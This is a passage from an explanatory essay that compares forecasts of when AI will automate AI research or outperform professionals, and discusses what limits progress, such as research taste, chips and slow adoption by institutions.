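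The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from its regular polls of AI experts and people with good records in forecasting tournaments. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked this panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The table compares the panel's medians with the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
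|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI does the whole of AI research | August 2027 in the scenario |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns on the job as well as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |
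| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Company goal of March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Automated researchers better than a team of the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Some of these dates differ because the forecasts are about different milestones. AI research happens on computers and has many measurable results, so models could automate it long before they could do every office job. But different definitions can't explain the whole gap, because Lifland and colleagues expect models to beat top experts at virtually everything about 20 years before the panel expects them to beat strong professionals, which is easier. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment and most of the famous proofs, so its members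 may have changed their minds since. The medians don't show whether the panelists doubted that models could make discoveries or expected other delays.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give no date. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also expect the speed at which AI changes the world to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. A hospital has to test a new drug, train its staff and satisfy a regulator whether a person or a model designed it. Someone could agree with every date in the November update and still expect these steps to take decades.

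### Where discovery changes the forecast

Doubts about discovery matter most for research taste. In the typical run that Lifland and colleagues kept, models already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, but this was inferred from the speed of progress rather than measured. Direct tests are less encouraging, since METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. However, those tests used public models, and Anthropic's internal models are stronger. Matching a median researcher may also be a modest achievement, since experts did so badly in Wen's test of predicting experiments.

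Forecasters also disagree, mostly implicitly, about whether AI needs another idea as valuable as the transformer. If existing methods are enough, engineering, tuning and more computing power can produce most of the remaining progress, and a system with ordinary research taste can do the work. If they aren't, someone has to find the new idea and recognise its value, possibly when small tests make it look useless. The transformer shows that such an idea can be a recombination of known parts, which suggests that models might find one. But it is a single case, and in Epoch AI's test the better of two leading models achieved at most about a third of the gain from a method that people had already found.

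The other disagreements have little to do with discovery. An agent that fails one task in five would do a job poorly however original it is, so Naam's objection would still hold if models had excellent ideas. The shortage of chips would hold back a laboratory of brilliant people too. The speed at which hospitals and offices adopt AI doesn't depend on originality either.

These limits would have different effects once models can do all the coding. If a company automates its engineering and the pace of progress then levels off at a few times what it was, either chips or taste must be holding it back. The company could find out which by giving its automated researchers twice as many chips. Chips were the limit if the researchers then make twice as many advances, and taste was the limit if they mostly run more experiments that weren't worth running.
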